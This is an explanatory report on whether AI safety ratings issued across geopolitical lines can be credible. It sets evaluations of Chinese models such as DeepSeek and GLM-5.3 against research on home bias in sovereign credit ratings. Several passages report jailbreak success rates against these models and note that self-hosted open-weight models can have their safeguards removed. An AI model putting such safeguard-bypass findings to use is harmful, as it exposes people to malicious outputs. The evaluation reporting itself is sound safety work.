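# Will AI safety ratings be trusted across geopolitical lines?

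## What is a cross-border AI safety rating, and what would make one credible?

A cross-border AI safety rating is a published judgment by a body in one country on the safety of an AI model or developer from another. On September 30, 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published one on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

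In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A reader in Jakarta deciding whether to use DeepSeek therefore got a cabinet secretary's argument for choosing American AI along with the measurements.

### Evaluation, rating, certification and licence

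An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. In one CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. The American reference models complied with 8%. A safety rating is a score, grade or comparative verdict that a rater publishes based on such results or on expert judgment. Raters choose which tests to run, which models to compare and how much each result should count, so two raters can agree on every test result and still publish different ratings.

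In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a more demanding kind of scrutiny, an audit that uses deep access to non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices and safety claims. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They regard the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. A rater in a rival country usually sees none of the developer's internal records, so it will seldom reach even the first level.

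Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a written standard. A licence is the government permission legally required to sell or operate a product. Of the four, only a licence inherently has legal force. American drug makers have needed approval before sale since a 1937 disaster in which a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people. A certificate gains legal force when a statute or contract requires one, as American law began to do for aviation in 1926.

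Evaluations and ratings are not binding on their own. CAISI cannot stop anyone from downloading a DeepSeek model, and its testing agreements with developers are voluntary, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the US government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", hence the office's new name.) But a rating can influence suppliers if a buyer uses it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement, according to NIST's list of the office's publications. A supplier who wants a federal contract may then have to care about a test that no law requires it to pass.

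### Who issues ratings

The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched the model GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Within eleven weeks, a US government office, an American competitor, a private security firm and a Japanese institute had each published a judgment on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The government office was CAISI. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. That test was for UK AISI's first public analysis of how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed models in cyber capability. Their Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is an association of existing research bodies, so it falls somewhere between a government office and the next type of rater.

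State-linked institutes are one step removed from a ministry. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on October 30. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. China's best-known institute of this type is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it invites Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments, so those ratings are domestic. The nearest American example is RAND, a non-profit that runs several federally funded research centres.

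Independent non-profits include Epoch AI in the United States and Apollo Research in London. The closest Chinese equivalent is Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of half a year earlier.

Companies rate each other's models too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. In tests by Irregular, a security firm with Israeli founders, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks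 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Chinese security firms such as Qi An Xin have also tested GLM-5.3, but as partners of its developer, Z.ai.

Everyone on this list has interests at stake. CAISI's official remit includes assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Anthropic sells a product that competes with GLM-5.3, and its researchers reported that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Non-profits often depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. These interests are a reason to check the results, and some results hold up. For instance, Z.ai's own figures agree with the Japanese finding. It reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known software flaws.

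### Accurate, believed, acted on

People who call a rating credible can mean that it is accurate, that its audience believes it, or that somebody acts on it. A rating can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

A safety rating can be accurate, believed or acted on without being either of the other two. Suppose an American office correctly finds that a Chinese model obeys most malicious requests after a jailbreak. A ministry in Jakarta dismisses the poor rating as trade policy and installs the model. Now suppose the testers set the model up wrongly and the rating is false. A bank in São Paulo believes the rating but keeps the model because it is cheap. A software supplier in Warsaw reruns the test and finds the mistake, but drops the model because its largest customer refuses anything with a bad rating.

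Airlines trusted the Boeing 737 MAX's safety certificate and flew the plane, although the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Even an accurate test result may persuade hardly anyone in a market where distrust is widespread. Brundage and colleagues cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 as a case where distrust spread across companies, and say such distrust can last for years.

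Each meaning also needs its own kind of evidence. Someone else has to repeat the test to show whether a rating is accurate. Surveys and official statements are evidence of belief, while contracts, bans and download counts are evidence of action, and neither belief nor action can be safely inferred from the other. NIST noted that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but most of that growth came before CAISI had published anything for buyers to believe or doubt. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, almost a year after the DeepSeek verdict. That is equally consistent with buyers disbelieving CAISI's numbers and with buyers accepting all of them but caring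 more about price.

A rating also has to be credible to somebody in particular, and a cross-border rating has four audiences:

- The rated developer needs enough detail to fix a fault or to contest an error. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual mistakes before publication, without letting them influence the conclusions.
- The developer's government has to decide whether to treat the rating as safety information or as a move in a trade dispute.
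- The rater's own public, if the rater is a government office, pays for the work and may take it as guidance on what to avoid.
- Buyers and governments in third countries are often choosing between American and Chinese models, and many of them have no testing staff of their own.

The same statement can persuade one of these audiences and put off another. Lutnick's language about American dominance may have gone down well with voters at home, but it made the accompanying measurements easy for officials in Beijing to dismiss and gave undecided governments a reason to question them. Few countries can run their own tests, as Japan's institute did when it published results for GLM-5.3 six weeks after CAISI's assessment.

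### Who can test what

Anyone with enough computing power can copy an open-weight model onto their own machines without the developer's agreement or knowledge. They can then test a fixed version as often as they like, examine its internal workings, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets outsiders send questions and read answers, on terms that it sets and can change. Before release, outsiders can't query the model unless the developer gives them access.

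Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, and the two kinds of model differ mostly at the middle levels.

| Access | What the tester gets | Released open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Anyone | Customers after release; invited testers before it |
| Gray-box | Partial view of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning | Anyone | Mostly by permission |
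| White-box | The parameters, architecture and full internal activity | Anyone | By permission, which is rare |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, company records | Mostly by permission | By permission, which is rare |

The bottom row shows the limits of "fully" testing an open-weight model. Outsiders can test the model itself, but they learn little about how the company makes safety decisions or how it trained the model, because Chinese developers do not usually publish their training data either. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, but these protect people only when whoever hosts the model keeps them switched on. NIST (2026) likewise warned, with CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, that users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

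Testers of closed models also face more mundane problems. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that update a model during an evaluation, or quietly substitute a weaker version when their servers are overloaded. Either change can spoil a comparison without the tester noticing.

American raters have access that Chinese raters lack, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which CAISI used in its DeepSeek comparison, is an exception. CAISI can download the Chinese models and also has voluntary agreements with American developers. A Chinese institute can test the best American model only as a customer, if the developer will sell to it, and some models are not on general sale. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, to selected users. UK AISI tested that model, so a foreign rater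 can get access to a restricted model, but only with the developer's consent.

Published faults will pile up faster for Chinese models than for American ones, even if the two are equally safe, because more people can examine the Chinese models. That access also helps China. A Chinese laboratory that doubts CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek can download the same parameters and rerun the public benchmarks, although it cannot repeat the private tests that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Outsiders cannot check a rating of an unreleased American model this way.

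This advantage is missing between a Chinese model's launch and the release of its weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment on July 23, but the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted them to a selection of their tests, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had to estimate its overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. The testers ran the closed American models in the same comparison with system-level safeguards disabled, to measure their full ability.

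The record on Chinese models is thinnest for testing before release. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before deployment, while CAISI and UK AISI had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before launch. Seven months later, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before.

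The January finding now needs qualification, but most of it still holds. Z.ai was already selling access to GLM-5.3 during those two weeks, so the partners' safety evaluation came before the release of the weights but after the model's first deployment. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab had earlier joined Z.ai in trials of the model that found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Those trials showed how good GLM-5.3 is at finding bugs in other people's software, but not how well its safeguards would hold against someone who wanted to exploit those bugs.

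## Do credit rating agencies favour their own countries?

Cross-border AI ratings are too few, and their scales too different, for anyone to measure whether raters favour their own countries. Economists can measure this in sovereign ratings, which grade how likely governments are to repay their debts. Credit rating agencies in several countries have graded the same governments for years on nearly the same scale, and the income, debt and inflation figures behind the grades are public. Governments also occasionally default, which shows which agencies had rated them too highly.

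Agencies combine statistics with judgment to make a sovereign rating. *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries* (Loussouarn and Vasse, 2025) explains that Fitch puts 17 indicators through a regression, while S&P looks up nine in scoring tables. A committee of analysts then weighs factors that are harder to measure, such as how well a country's institutions work, and settles on a grade from AAA to D. Each step on that scale is called a notch. Some investors' rules forbid them to hold bonds below a certain grade, so a downgrade of one notch can stop them from holding a government's bonds.

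Loussouarn and Vasse count a committee's departure from the statistics as bias only if it is subjective, systematic and wrong. Economists have good evidence that these departures are systematic, but much less evidence on whether they are wrong.

### Nine agencies, 143 governments

The main study of this question is *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017). It covers monthly ratings of up to 143 governments between January 1990 and June 2013, from nine agencies based in six countries. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, known as the Big Three because they dominate the business, are American. Two others are Japanese, and Canada, China, Cyprus and Germany have one each.

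Moody's rated the United States AAA in June 2013, while Dagong, the Chinese agency, rated it A, five notches lower. Japan, the example in Fuchs and Gehring's 2013 draft, had an AAA from a Japanese agency, AA-minus or lower from the Big Three, and an A from Dagong. The table converts the grades to numbers, with AAA as 21. It includes France because French shareholders owned a large part of Fitch, and Kuwait because Kuwaiti shareholders owned a large part of Capital Intelligence, the Cypriot agency.

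| Country | Average from home agencies | Average from other agencies | Gap in notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20.5 | 17.4 | +3.1 |
| China | 21 | 18 | +3.0 |
| Cyprus | 7 | 4.4 | +2.6 |
| France | 21 | 19.9 | +1.1 |
| United States | 20.7 | 19.8 | +0.9 |
| Canada | 21 | 20.7 | +0.3 |
| Germany | 21 | 20.9 | +0.1 |
| Kuwait | 18 | 19 | −1.0 |

Seven of the eight countries did better at home, but the gaps could have innocent causes. An agency may be lenient with everybody. Or it may care more about growth than about debt, and its home country may happen to be growing fast. To separate favouritism from these possibilities, Fuchs and Gehring estimated a regression that in simplified form looks like this:

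rating = β × closeness + γ × economy + δ × politics + agency effect + month effect + error

- The rating is the grade that one agency gave one government in one month, from 1 to 21.
- Closeness is a tie between the agency's home country and the rated country. Fuchs and Gehring tried eight measures of it, one at a time. The simplest is whether the two are the same country. β is the number of notches that one unit of closeness adds.
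- Economy and politics are the facts that ought to decide a rating, such as income per head, government debt, past defaults, the rule of law and armed conflict. γ and δ are the weights that agencies give them.
- The agency effect absorbs an agency's general leniency or severity, and the month effect absorbs shocks that hit all ratings at once.
- The error is whatever remains unexplained.

Agencies rated their home country 0.95 notches higher than other countries with the same characteristics, a gap that would be zero if they graded on the facts alone. Economic and political facts explain 86% of the variation in ratings before any measure of closeness is added. From September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and investors began to doubt government bonds they had treated as safe, the home-country premium rose to 1.7 notches.

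Countries that shared an official language with the agency's home country also got ratings about 0.7 notches higher. Fuchs and Gehring used a finer measure as well, which scores how distantly two languages are related from 0 to 100. The Netherlands is 79 points from the United States on this measure and China is 99. From September 2008, an extra 20 points of distance was associated with a rating about half a notch lower.

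Bank exposure had a smaller and statistically weaker effect. A country's rating was one notch higher for every 22 percentage points of the home banks' foreign exposure held in that country. In January 2009, German banks had 5.5% of their foreign exposure in Ireland, which would be worth a quarter of a notch at that rate.

Fuchs and Gehring concluded that the evidence for political favouritism was weak at best. Over the whole period, countries that voted with the agency's home country at the United Nations got no significant advantage. After September 2008, small advantages appeared for these countries and for those receiving more American military aid, but the military-aid result did not hold up when they examined the agencies one by one. They found no effect of racial or ethnic distance.

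The strictest version of the regression compares only the ratings that different agencies gave the same country in the same year. This controls for everything about the country that year, whether or not economists can measure it, including the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, which is a legitimate reason to rate the United States highly. In this version, the home premium fell to 0.7 notches but remained highly statistically significant. The effect of linguistic distance roughly halved, and the bonus for a shared official language disappeared.

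This comparison doesn't account for an agency that gives growth more weight than its rivals do. So Fuchs and Gehring also estimated each agency's weights from its ratings of foreign countries and used them to predict its home country's grade. Dagong, Fitch, Capital Intelligence and Japan's R&I had clearly rated their home countries above the predicted grade. The German agency Feri at first appeared not to favour Germany, because its weights predicted a grade above AAA, the top of the scale. With a method that accounts for this upper limit, Feri, Moody's, S&P and the other Japanese agency also showed a significant home premium. Only the Canadian agency showed none under either method.

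### Better informed or more hopeful?

Home raters might give their own country higher grades because they know it better. In that case, a foreign reader should trust the home rating more than the others. Or home raters might know nothing extra and take a kinder view of the same facts.

Fuchs and Gehring explain that knowing less about a country can lower its rating, not just make it less precise, because greater uncertainty can raise the estimated chance of default. Suppose an agency expects a government to have cash of μ when its debts fall due, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of σ, and the government defaults if it has less than z. The chance of default is then Φ((z − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agency expects 100 and the government needs 80, an uncertainty of 10 gives a 2% chance of default and an uncertainty of 20 gives 16%. An honest agency would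 therefore give different grades to two countries with identical expected finances if it knew one of them less well.

Fuchs and Gehring tested this explanation in several ways. If home agencies were better informed, they should be the first to change a rating when conditions change, but if anything they moved later than foreign agencies. Poor information should also matter less to the Big Three, which have thousands of staff, than to small agencies, but linguistic distance lowered both groups' ratings by about the same amount. Having an office in the rated country did not reduce the effect for any of the four agencies they checked. Accounting for how much information each government publishes did not reduce it either.

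Their evidence for the kinder view comes from a survey that asked Europeans how much they trusted people from other countries. Feri gave higher ratings to countries whose people Germans trusted more. Once the regression included trust, linguistic distance no longer had a significant effect.

Together, the tests against the information explanation are fairly convincing, though none can detect private knowledge that doesn't show up in offices or published statistics. The test for trust is much weaker because it covers one agency and only those European countries with survey data, which cut the observations from 8,730 to 2,334. The estimated effect of linguistic distance fell only from 0.020 to 0.015 notches per point, so it may have lost statistical significance mainly because the sample was smaller. Germans may also trust some nations more because those nations have kept their promises, in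 which case trust is itself a kind of information. Fuchs and Gehring tried to rule this out by adding a measure of government stability, and trust still mattered, but stable governments can also break their promises.

### Dagong and the role of politics

Political favouritism looks most plausible at Dagong. Fuchs and Gehring found that as China's finances worsened after 2011, the gap widened between Dagong's AAA for China and the rating its own weights implied. Dagong rated Malaysia, which often votes with China at the United Nations, an average of two notches higher than the Big Three did. Bush (2021) concluded in the *Journal of Financial Regulation* that Dagong's ratings followed China's geopolitical interests and favoured its allies and its suppliers of raw materials.

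This is compatible with the weak result for geopolitics across all nine agencies. Most of them were private companies in countries allied with the United States, and an average across them can easily hide one agency that behaves differently. Dähler (2020), in *Bias or ignorance?*, goes further and argues that Fuchs and Gehring missed a general political bias because they lacked data on Chinese loans that borrowers had not reported and on swap lines, which are agreements between central banks to supply each other with currency. Dähler proposes a test using such data but does not complete it, so for now the argument rests on examples. In 2018, Dagong rated the United States BBB+, six or seven notches lower than the Big Three did, and rated Israel two or three notches lower than they did.

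One agency's ratings can also be higher than another's because the two use the same letters differently. *Credit ratings of domestic and global agencies* (2017), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared Chinese and global agencies' ratings of the same Chinese firms. The Chinese ratings were six to seven notches higher on average, so an AA from a Chinese agency could correspond to a BBB from a global one. The paper therefore also compared how the agencies ranked the firms, and found that Chinese agencies gave firms more credit for their size. A more generous scale does not explain Dagong's sovereign ratings, because it would raise every country's grade, and Dagong rated China higher than the Big Three did but the United States lower.

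### The missing variable

Critics of bias studies say the researchers left out a factor that affects repayment, usually the quality of a country's institutions. In *Are the Credit Rating Agencies Biased Against MENA Countries?*, Yalta and Yalta (2018) showed how easily such an omission can create the appearance of bias. They studied the Big Three's ratings of 99 countries and, after accounting for government effectiveness, found no special bias by Fitch or S&P against any region. When they removed that variable, all three agencies appeared biased against some regions, including sub-Saharan Africa, Central and South Asia and the former Soviet economies.

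The objection is strong against claims of regional bias. It is much weaker against Fuchs and Gehring's home premium, because a country's institutions are the same whichever agency rates it. If Dagong and Moody's grade China differently in the same year, no missing fact about China can explain the difference.

The objection applies more strongly to Yalta and Yalta's own finding of a large bias towards the United States. They used ratings only from American agencies, so they could not separate favouritism from the real advantages of having the world's largest economy and its currency. They acknowledge that these advantages alone might explain the gap. They also found higher ratings for countries that host American troops, but by their definition 93 of the 99 countries hosted them, so the result depends on how the other six differ from the rest.

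*Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings* (Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to select variables from a long list of economic, political and default-history measures, to reduce the risk of missing a relevant one. The model explained about 90% of the variation in the Big Three's ratings of countries excluded from its training data. Members of the G7 group of rich democracies were still rated 1.2 notches higher than their characteristics justified, and European Union members 1.1 notches higher, while Southeast Asian countries were rated 1.2 notches lower. The paper estimates that these deviations widened the interest-rate gap between the G7 and Southeast Asia by 0.63 percentage points.

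English-speaking countries had no advantage in this study. Kapstein and colleagues say this contrasts with Fuchs and Gehring's results, but the bonus for a shared official language had also disappeared in Fuchs and Gehring's strictest test.

The choice of variables matters most for Africa. Ghana's finance ministry complained of institutional bias against African economies after a downgrade in 2022, and many African leaders agree. The raw figures in Loussouarn and Vasse help to explain why. In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, 55% of rated countries in sub-Saharan Africa were downgraded at least once, against 16% of advanced economies. Yet advanced economies generally had deeper recessions and added more debt.

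Loussouarn and Vasse don't treat this as proof, since many African governments depend on volatile commodity exports and have less capacity to absorb a shock. Kapstein and colleagues found that, contrary to what critics allege, African countries were rated about 0.9 notches higher than their characteristics justified. Such excessive optimism may have helped countries such as Zambia and Ghana to borrow too much. The researchers also mention a possible innocent reason for the higher ratings, which is that analysts expect international lenders to rescue African governments.

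Controlling for institutional quality can also hide bias. Most measures of it rely on expert opinion, including the World Bank's governance indicators, which Kapstein and colleagues used. If those experts are too pessimistic about Africa, unfairly low ratings will look fair in a regression that uses their scores. NatureFinance's *When perception becomes penalty in sovereign credit ratings* makes a related criticism of the agencies, linking their heavy use of expert judgment to very high borrowing costs. Without an agreed measure of institutional quality, the question of whether the agencies are biased against Africa remains unresolved.

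### Do the extra notches predict default?

Default records could settle whether home agencies favour their own countries or know something that other agencies do not. Countries rated higher by their home agency would default less often than the other agencies' ratings imply if the home agency knew more, and as often as those ratings imply if it were favouring them.

Sovereign ratings rank governments well by default risk across the world as a whole. Loussouarn and Vasse calculated how often governments defaulted within five years of holding a given grade between 1990 and 2023. No government rated AAA did. Among governments with B grades, 13% of those rated by Fitch and 17% of those rated by S&P defaulted. Among those with the lowest grades, the figures were 36% for Fitch and 40% for S&P.

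Loussouarn and Vasse conclude that there are too few defaults for a robust test of regional bias. Only 51 defaults involved a government that Fitch or S&P was rating at the time, and 28 of those were in Latin America, where a few countries defaulted repeatedly. African governments often defaulted less than others with the same grade, which might mean that the agencies had been too harsh on them, but the count leaves out many African defaults of the 1990s, which happened before the agencies rated those countries.

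The home premium is even harder to test, because only one of the eight home countries in the table above, Cyprus, has defaulted since 1990. Its home agency rated it B in June 2013, when the other agencies averaged CCC, and S&P declared it in default that year. The agency that knew Cyprus best therefore rated it too high, but this is a single case, and Fitch, unlike S&P, did not count the debt swap as a default.

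The euro-area debt crisis was a bigger failure. Greece defaulted in 2012, five years after Fitch and S&P had both rated it A. The agencies had kept ratings high across southern Europe while debts built up, then cut them quickly. In *The Damaging Bias of Sovereign Ratings*, Vernazza and Nielsen (2015) separated the part of the Big Three's ratings that ten economic and other variables could explain from the remainder, which they attributed to the committees' judgment. Loussouarn and Vasse cite this among several studies that blame the speed of the downgrades partly on earlier overoptimism. Home bias in the strict sense can't be the cause, because the agencies were American and were rating European countries. A more likely cause is faith in the new currency, which every agency could share, so comparing their ratings would not have revealed the mistake.

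Defaults are scarce, so Kapstein and colleagues used bond prices instead. They built an imaginary portfolio of bonds that would have been investment grade if ratings had depended only on the measured facts, and compared it with one based on the actual ratings. The imaginary portfolio earned 0.14 percentage points more a year, and its returns varied slightly less. This suggests that when the agencies departed from what the measured facts implied, they gave investors no useful information about risk. But the data cover only the 18 years from 2002 to 2019, and a real danger that occurs once in 50 years might not be detectable in prices from that period.

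There is good evidence that agencies rate their own countries higher. There are also a few signs that the higher ratings don't reflect any extra knowledge about those countries, but the defaults that would prove this have not happened.

### Which of these biases could affect AI ratings?

Cultural bias can affect a rating only where raters use judgment. A panel of experts grading a company's safety practices has much more room for judgment than someone scoring a benchmark with right and wrong answers, where most of the judgment lies in choosing the questions. In credit ratings, the effect of linguistic distance was about twice as strong among low-rated countries as among high-rated ones. De Moor, Luitel and colleagues (2018), in *Subjectivity in sovereign credit ratings*, likewise found that the part of a rating tied to lobbying and to familiarity with the United States was largest for low-rated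 countries. By analogy, unfamiliarity may do the most harm to AI developers with poor reputations abroad.

Commercial interests are at least as strong in AI as in credit rating. Banks own shares in rating agencies and stand to lose when an agency downgrades a government that owes them money. Competition between agencies may also affect ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch had gained market share. But no big credit rating agency sells a rival to what it rates, as Anthropic did when it published a verdict on GLM-5.3.

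The comparison with credit ratings is least reassuring on state pressure. Governments have some hold over the agencies because regulators decide whose ratings banks may use to calculate how much capital they need. Two weeks after the small American agency Egan-Jones downgraded the United States in 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against it over statements in an old application. S&P said a $5 billion government lawsuit was retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States. These are anecdotes, and Fuchs and Gehring found only weak signs that geopolitics affected ratings overall. But the agencies they studied are private companies that a government has to pressure from outside, whereas CAISI is part of the government.

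Outsiders can repeat a public test on an open-weight model, which gives AI ratings one advantage over credit ratings, since nobody can go back and audit Greece in 2007. But repeating a test doesn't show whether models that do badly on it go on to cause more harm. For credit ratings, researchers can make the equivalent check by seeing whether borrowers with low ratings default more often.

Credit ratings can be checked against defaults, which usually have a date and a known debtor, and agencies publish the results, as in S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). AI safety ratings are harder to check because severe AI harms are rare, and investigators may struggle to trace one to a particular model or to agree on how far the model was to blame. Developers also replace models so quickly that a flawed one may be out of use before it causes harm. If 34 years of sovereign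 defaults were too few to show whether credit ratings treat regions fairly, a biased AI rater could go uncorrected for a very long time.

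## What happened when countries set up their own credit rating agencies?

Several governments and companies have set up their own credit rating agencies in response to perceived bias at Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Those three do an estimated 95% of the business, according to the African Peer Review Mechanism's *An Africa Credit Rating Agency (AfCRA)*. Supporters expect a new agency to correct the existing bias, while critics expect it to add its own. A new agency can change little abroad unless foreign investors or regulators use its ratings, and most of the new agencies have found few who do.

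### Dagong and the American regulator

Dagong started in 1994 as a private agency rating Chinese borrowers. In July 2010 it published its first ratings of governments, giving the United States AA and China AA+ for debt in its own currency. S&P ranked the two countries in the opposite order at the time, with the United States at AAA and China at A+.

Dagong said it wanted to enter the American market to protect China's interests as the largest creditor there. *Financial war or culture clash* (Investing in Chinese Stocks, 2010) reproduces a statement in which Dagong claimed "the right to protect the creditor country's interest". China held $846.7 billion of US government debt that July. Lenders have good reason to want a sceptical view of a borrower, especially since borrowers pay for most of the Big Three's ratings. But Dagong was offering to protect one lender, so other investors could fairly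 wonder whether its ratings were meant for them.

Dagong applied in December 2009 to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would have given its ratings official standing in the United States. In an April 2010 notice, the Federal Register's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2010), the SEC gave two possible grounds for refusal. The first was that Dagong had no American office, rated no American companies and had no American subscribers. The second was that the SEC could not establish whether Chinese law would let it inspect Dagong's records. Dagong proposed that China's securities regulator first remove any state secrets from the documents. The SEC cited that proposal when it rejected the application, according to China Economic Review's *Dagong threatens legal action after SEC rejection*.

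Dagong called the decision discriminatory, according to Shine's *US rejection is 'discrimination'*. The timing is evidence against simple retaliation, because the SEC raised both objections three months before Dagong rated the United States below China. The SEC has also registered foreign agencies, including Japan Credit Rating Agency in 2007 and Mexico's HR Ratings in 2012, according to its *Current NRSROs*. Both agencies come from countries friendly to the United States, so their registrations don't show how the SEC would have treated a Chinese agency with open records. Even if Dagong had opened an office in New York, the Chinese government would still have controlled its files.

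European regulators were more welcoming and registered a Dagong subsidiary in Milan in 2013, but it attracted little business and later gave up the registration. Bush concluded that Dagong's expansion had achieved little in either market.

Dagong's reputation suffered most in China. In August 2018 Chinese regulators suspended it from rating debt for a year because it had charged high consulting fees to companies it rated. Many Chinese companies were defaulting then, including some with fairly high domestic ratings, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Credit Rating Firm Hit by Business Ban* (2018). Dagong had required at least 26 bond issuers to buy its consulting software before it would raise their ratings, as Caixin Global's *State Firm Takes Over Disgraced Credit Rating Agency Dagong* (2019) reported. In April 2019 the government-backed China Reform Holdings agreed to take a 58%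 stake in Dagong, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese State Owned Firm Overtakes Smeared Dagong Global Credit Rating to Restructure*.

Dagong was still one of the three largest agencies in China by market share after the scandal. Its presence abroad is small. A Hong Kong unit has held a licence since May 2024 and has eight licensed staff, according to The SFC Network's *Dagong Global Hong Kong Limited*.

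Dagong was privately owned both when it sold better grades and when it issued the ratings that favoured China's allies, so private ownership did not prevent either kind of bias.

### Russia's captive market

S&P and Moody's cut Russia's rating below investment grade in early 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea and Western countries imposed sanctions. Later that year, 27 Russian companies and banks founded the Analytical Credit Rating Agency (ACRA) with the central bank's support, each taking an equal stake. Russia also tightened its rules for foreign agencies, and Moody's and Fitch stopped issuing ratings on the Russian national scale, which ranks the country's borrowers against one another. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union banned agencies from rating Russian borrowers, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch withdrew their remaining ratings.

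ACRA has many users because Russia's central bank requires ratings from agencies it has approved. These users have no Western alternative, so their number is poor evidence of trust. ACRA's national scale puts the Russian government at AAA as the benchmark for everyone else, so its grades cannot be compared directly with the Big Three's. Most Western investors have little reason to consult ACRA because sanctions keep them out of Russian bonds.

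In 2013 Dagong tried another way to address the problem of nationality, launching the Universal Credit Rating Group in Hong Kong with RusRating of Russia and Egan-Jones of the United States. The group promised ratings that would not represent any single country's interests.

But the group's partners had little official recognition themselves. The SEC had refused to recognise Dagong, and five months before the launch Egan-Jones had agreed to give up its recognised status for rating governments for at least 18 months, to settle the case over its old application. The group never gained a significant place in the market. Egan-Jones still lacks recognised status for rating governments, because in August 2026 the SEC declined its application to register for government securities, according to Egan-Jones (2026).

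### Scope and the European Central Bank

The Berlin agency Scope began issuing credit ratings in 2012, when many Europeans thought the Big Three were biased against Europe and knew too little about it. Scope Group's *ECB accepts Scope Ratings in its credit assessment framework ECAF* (2023) quotes Scope's chief executive as saying that Europe needs its own financial infrastructure to support its "independence and sovereignty". Scope's founders had much the same motive as the backers of other national agencies, but Scope won acceptance from a major official user, the European Central Bank.

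Banks can borrow from the European Central Bank (ECB) by pledging bonds as security. For many of these bonds, the ECB relies on ratings from agencies on an approved list. In November 2023 the ECB announced that it had accepted Scope as the fifth agency on the list (ECB, 2023). The ECB started using Scope's ratings on December 16, 2024, according to RankiaPro's *ECB to incorporate Scope Ratings in credit assessment for collateral eligibility* (2024). That was 12 years after Scope issued its first credit ratings.

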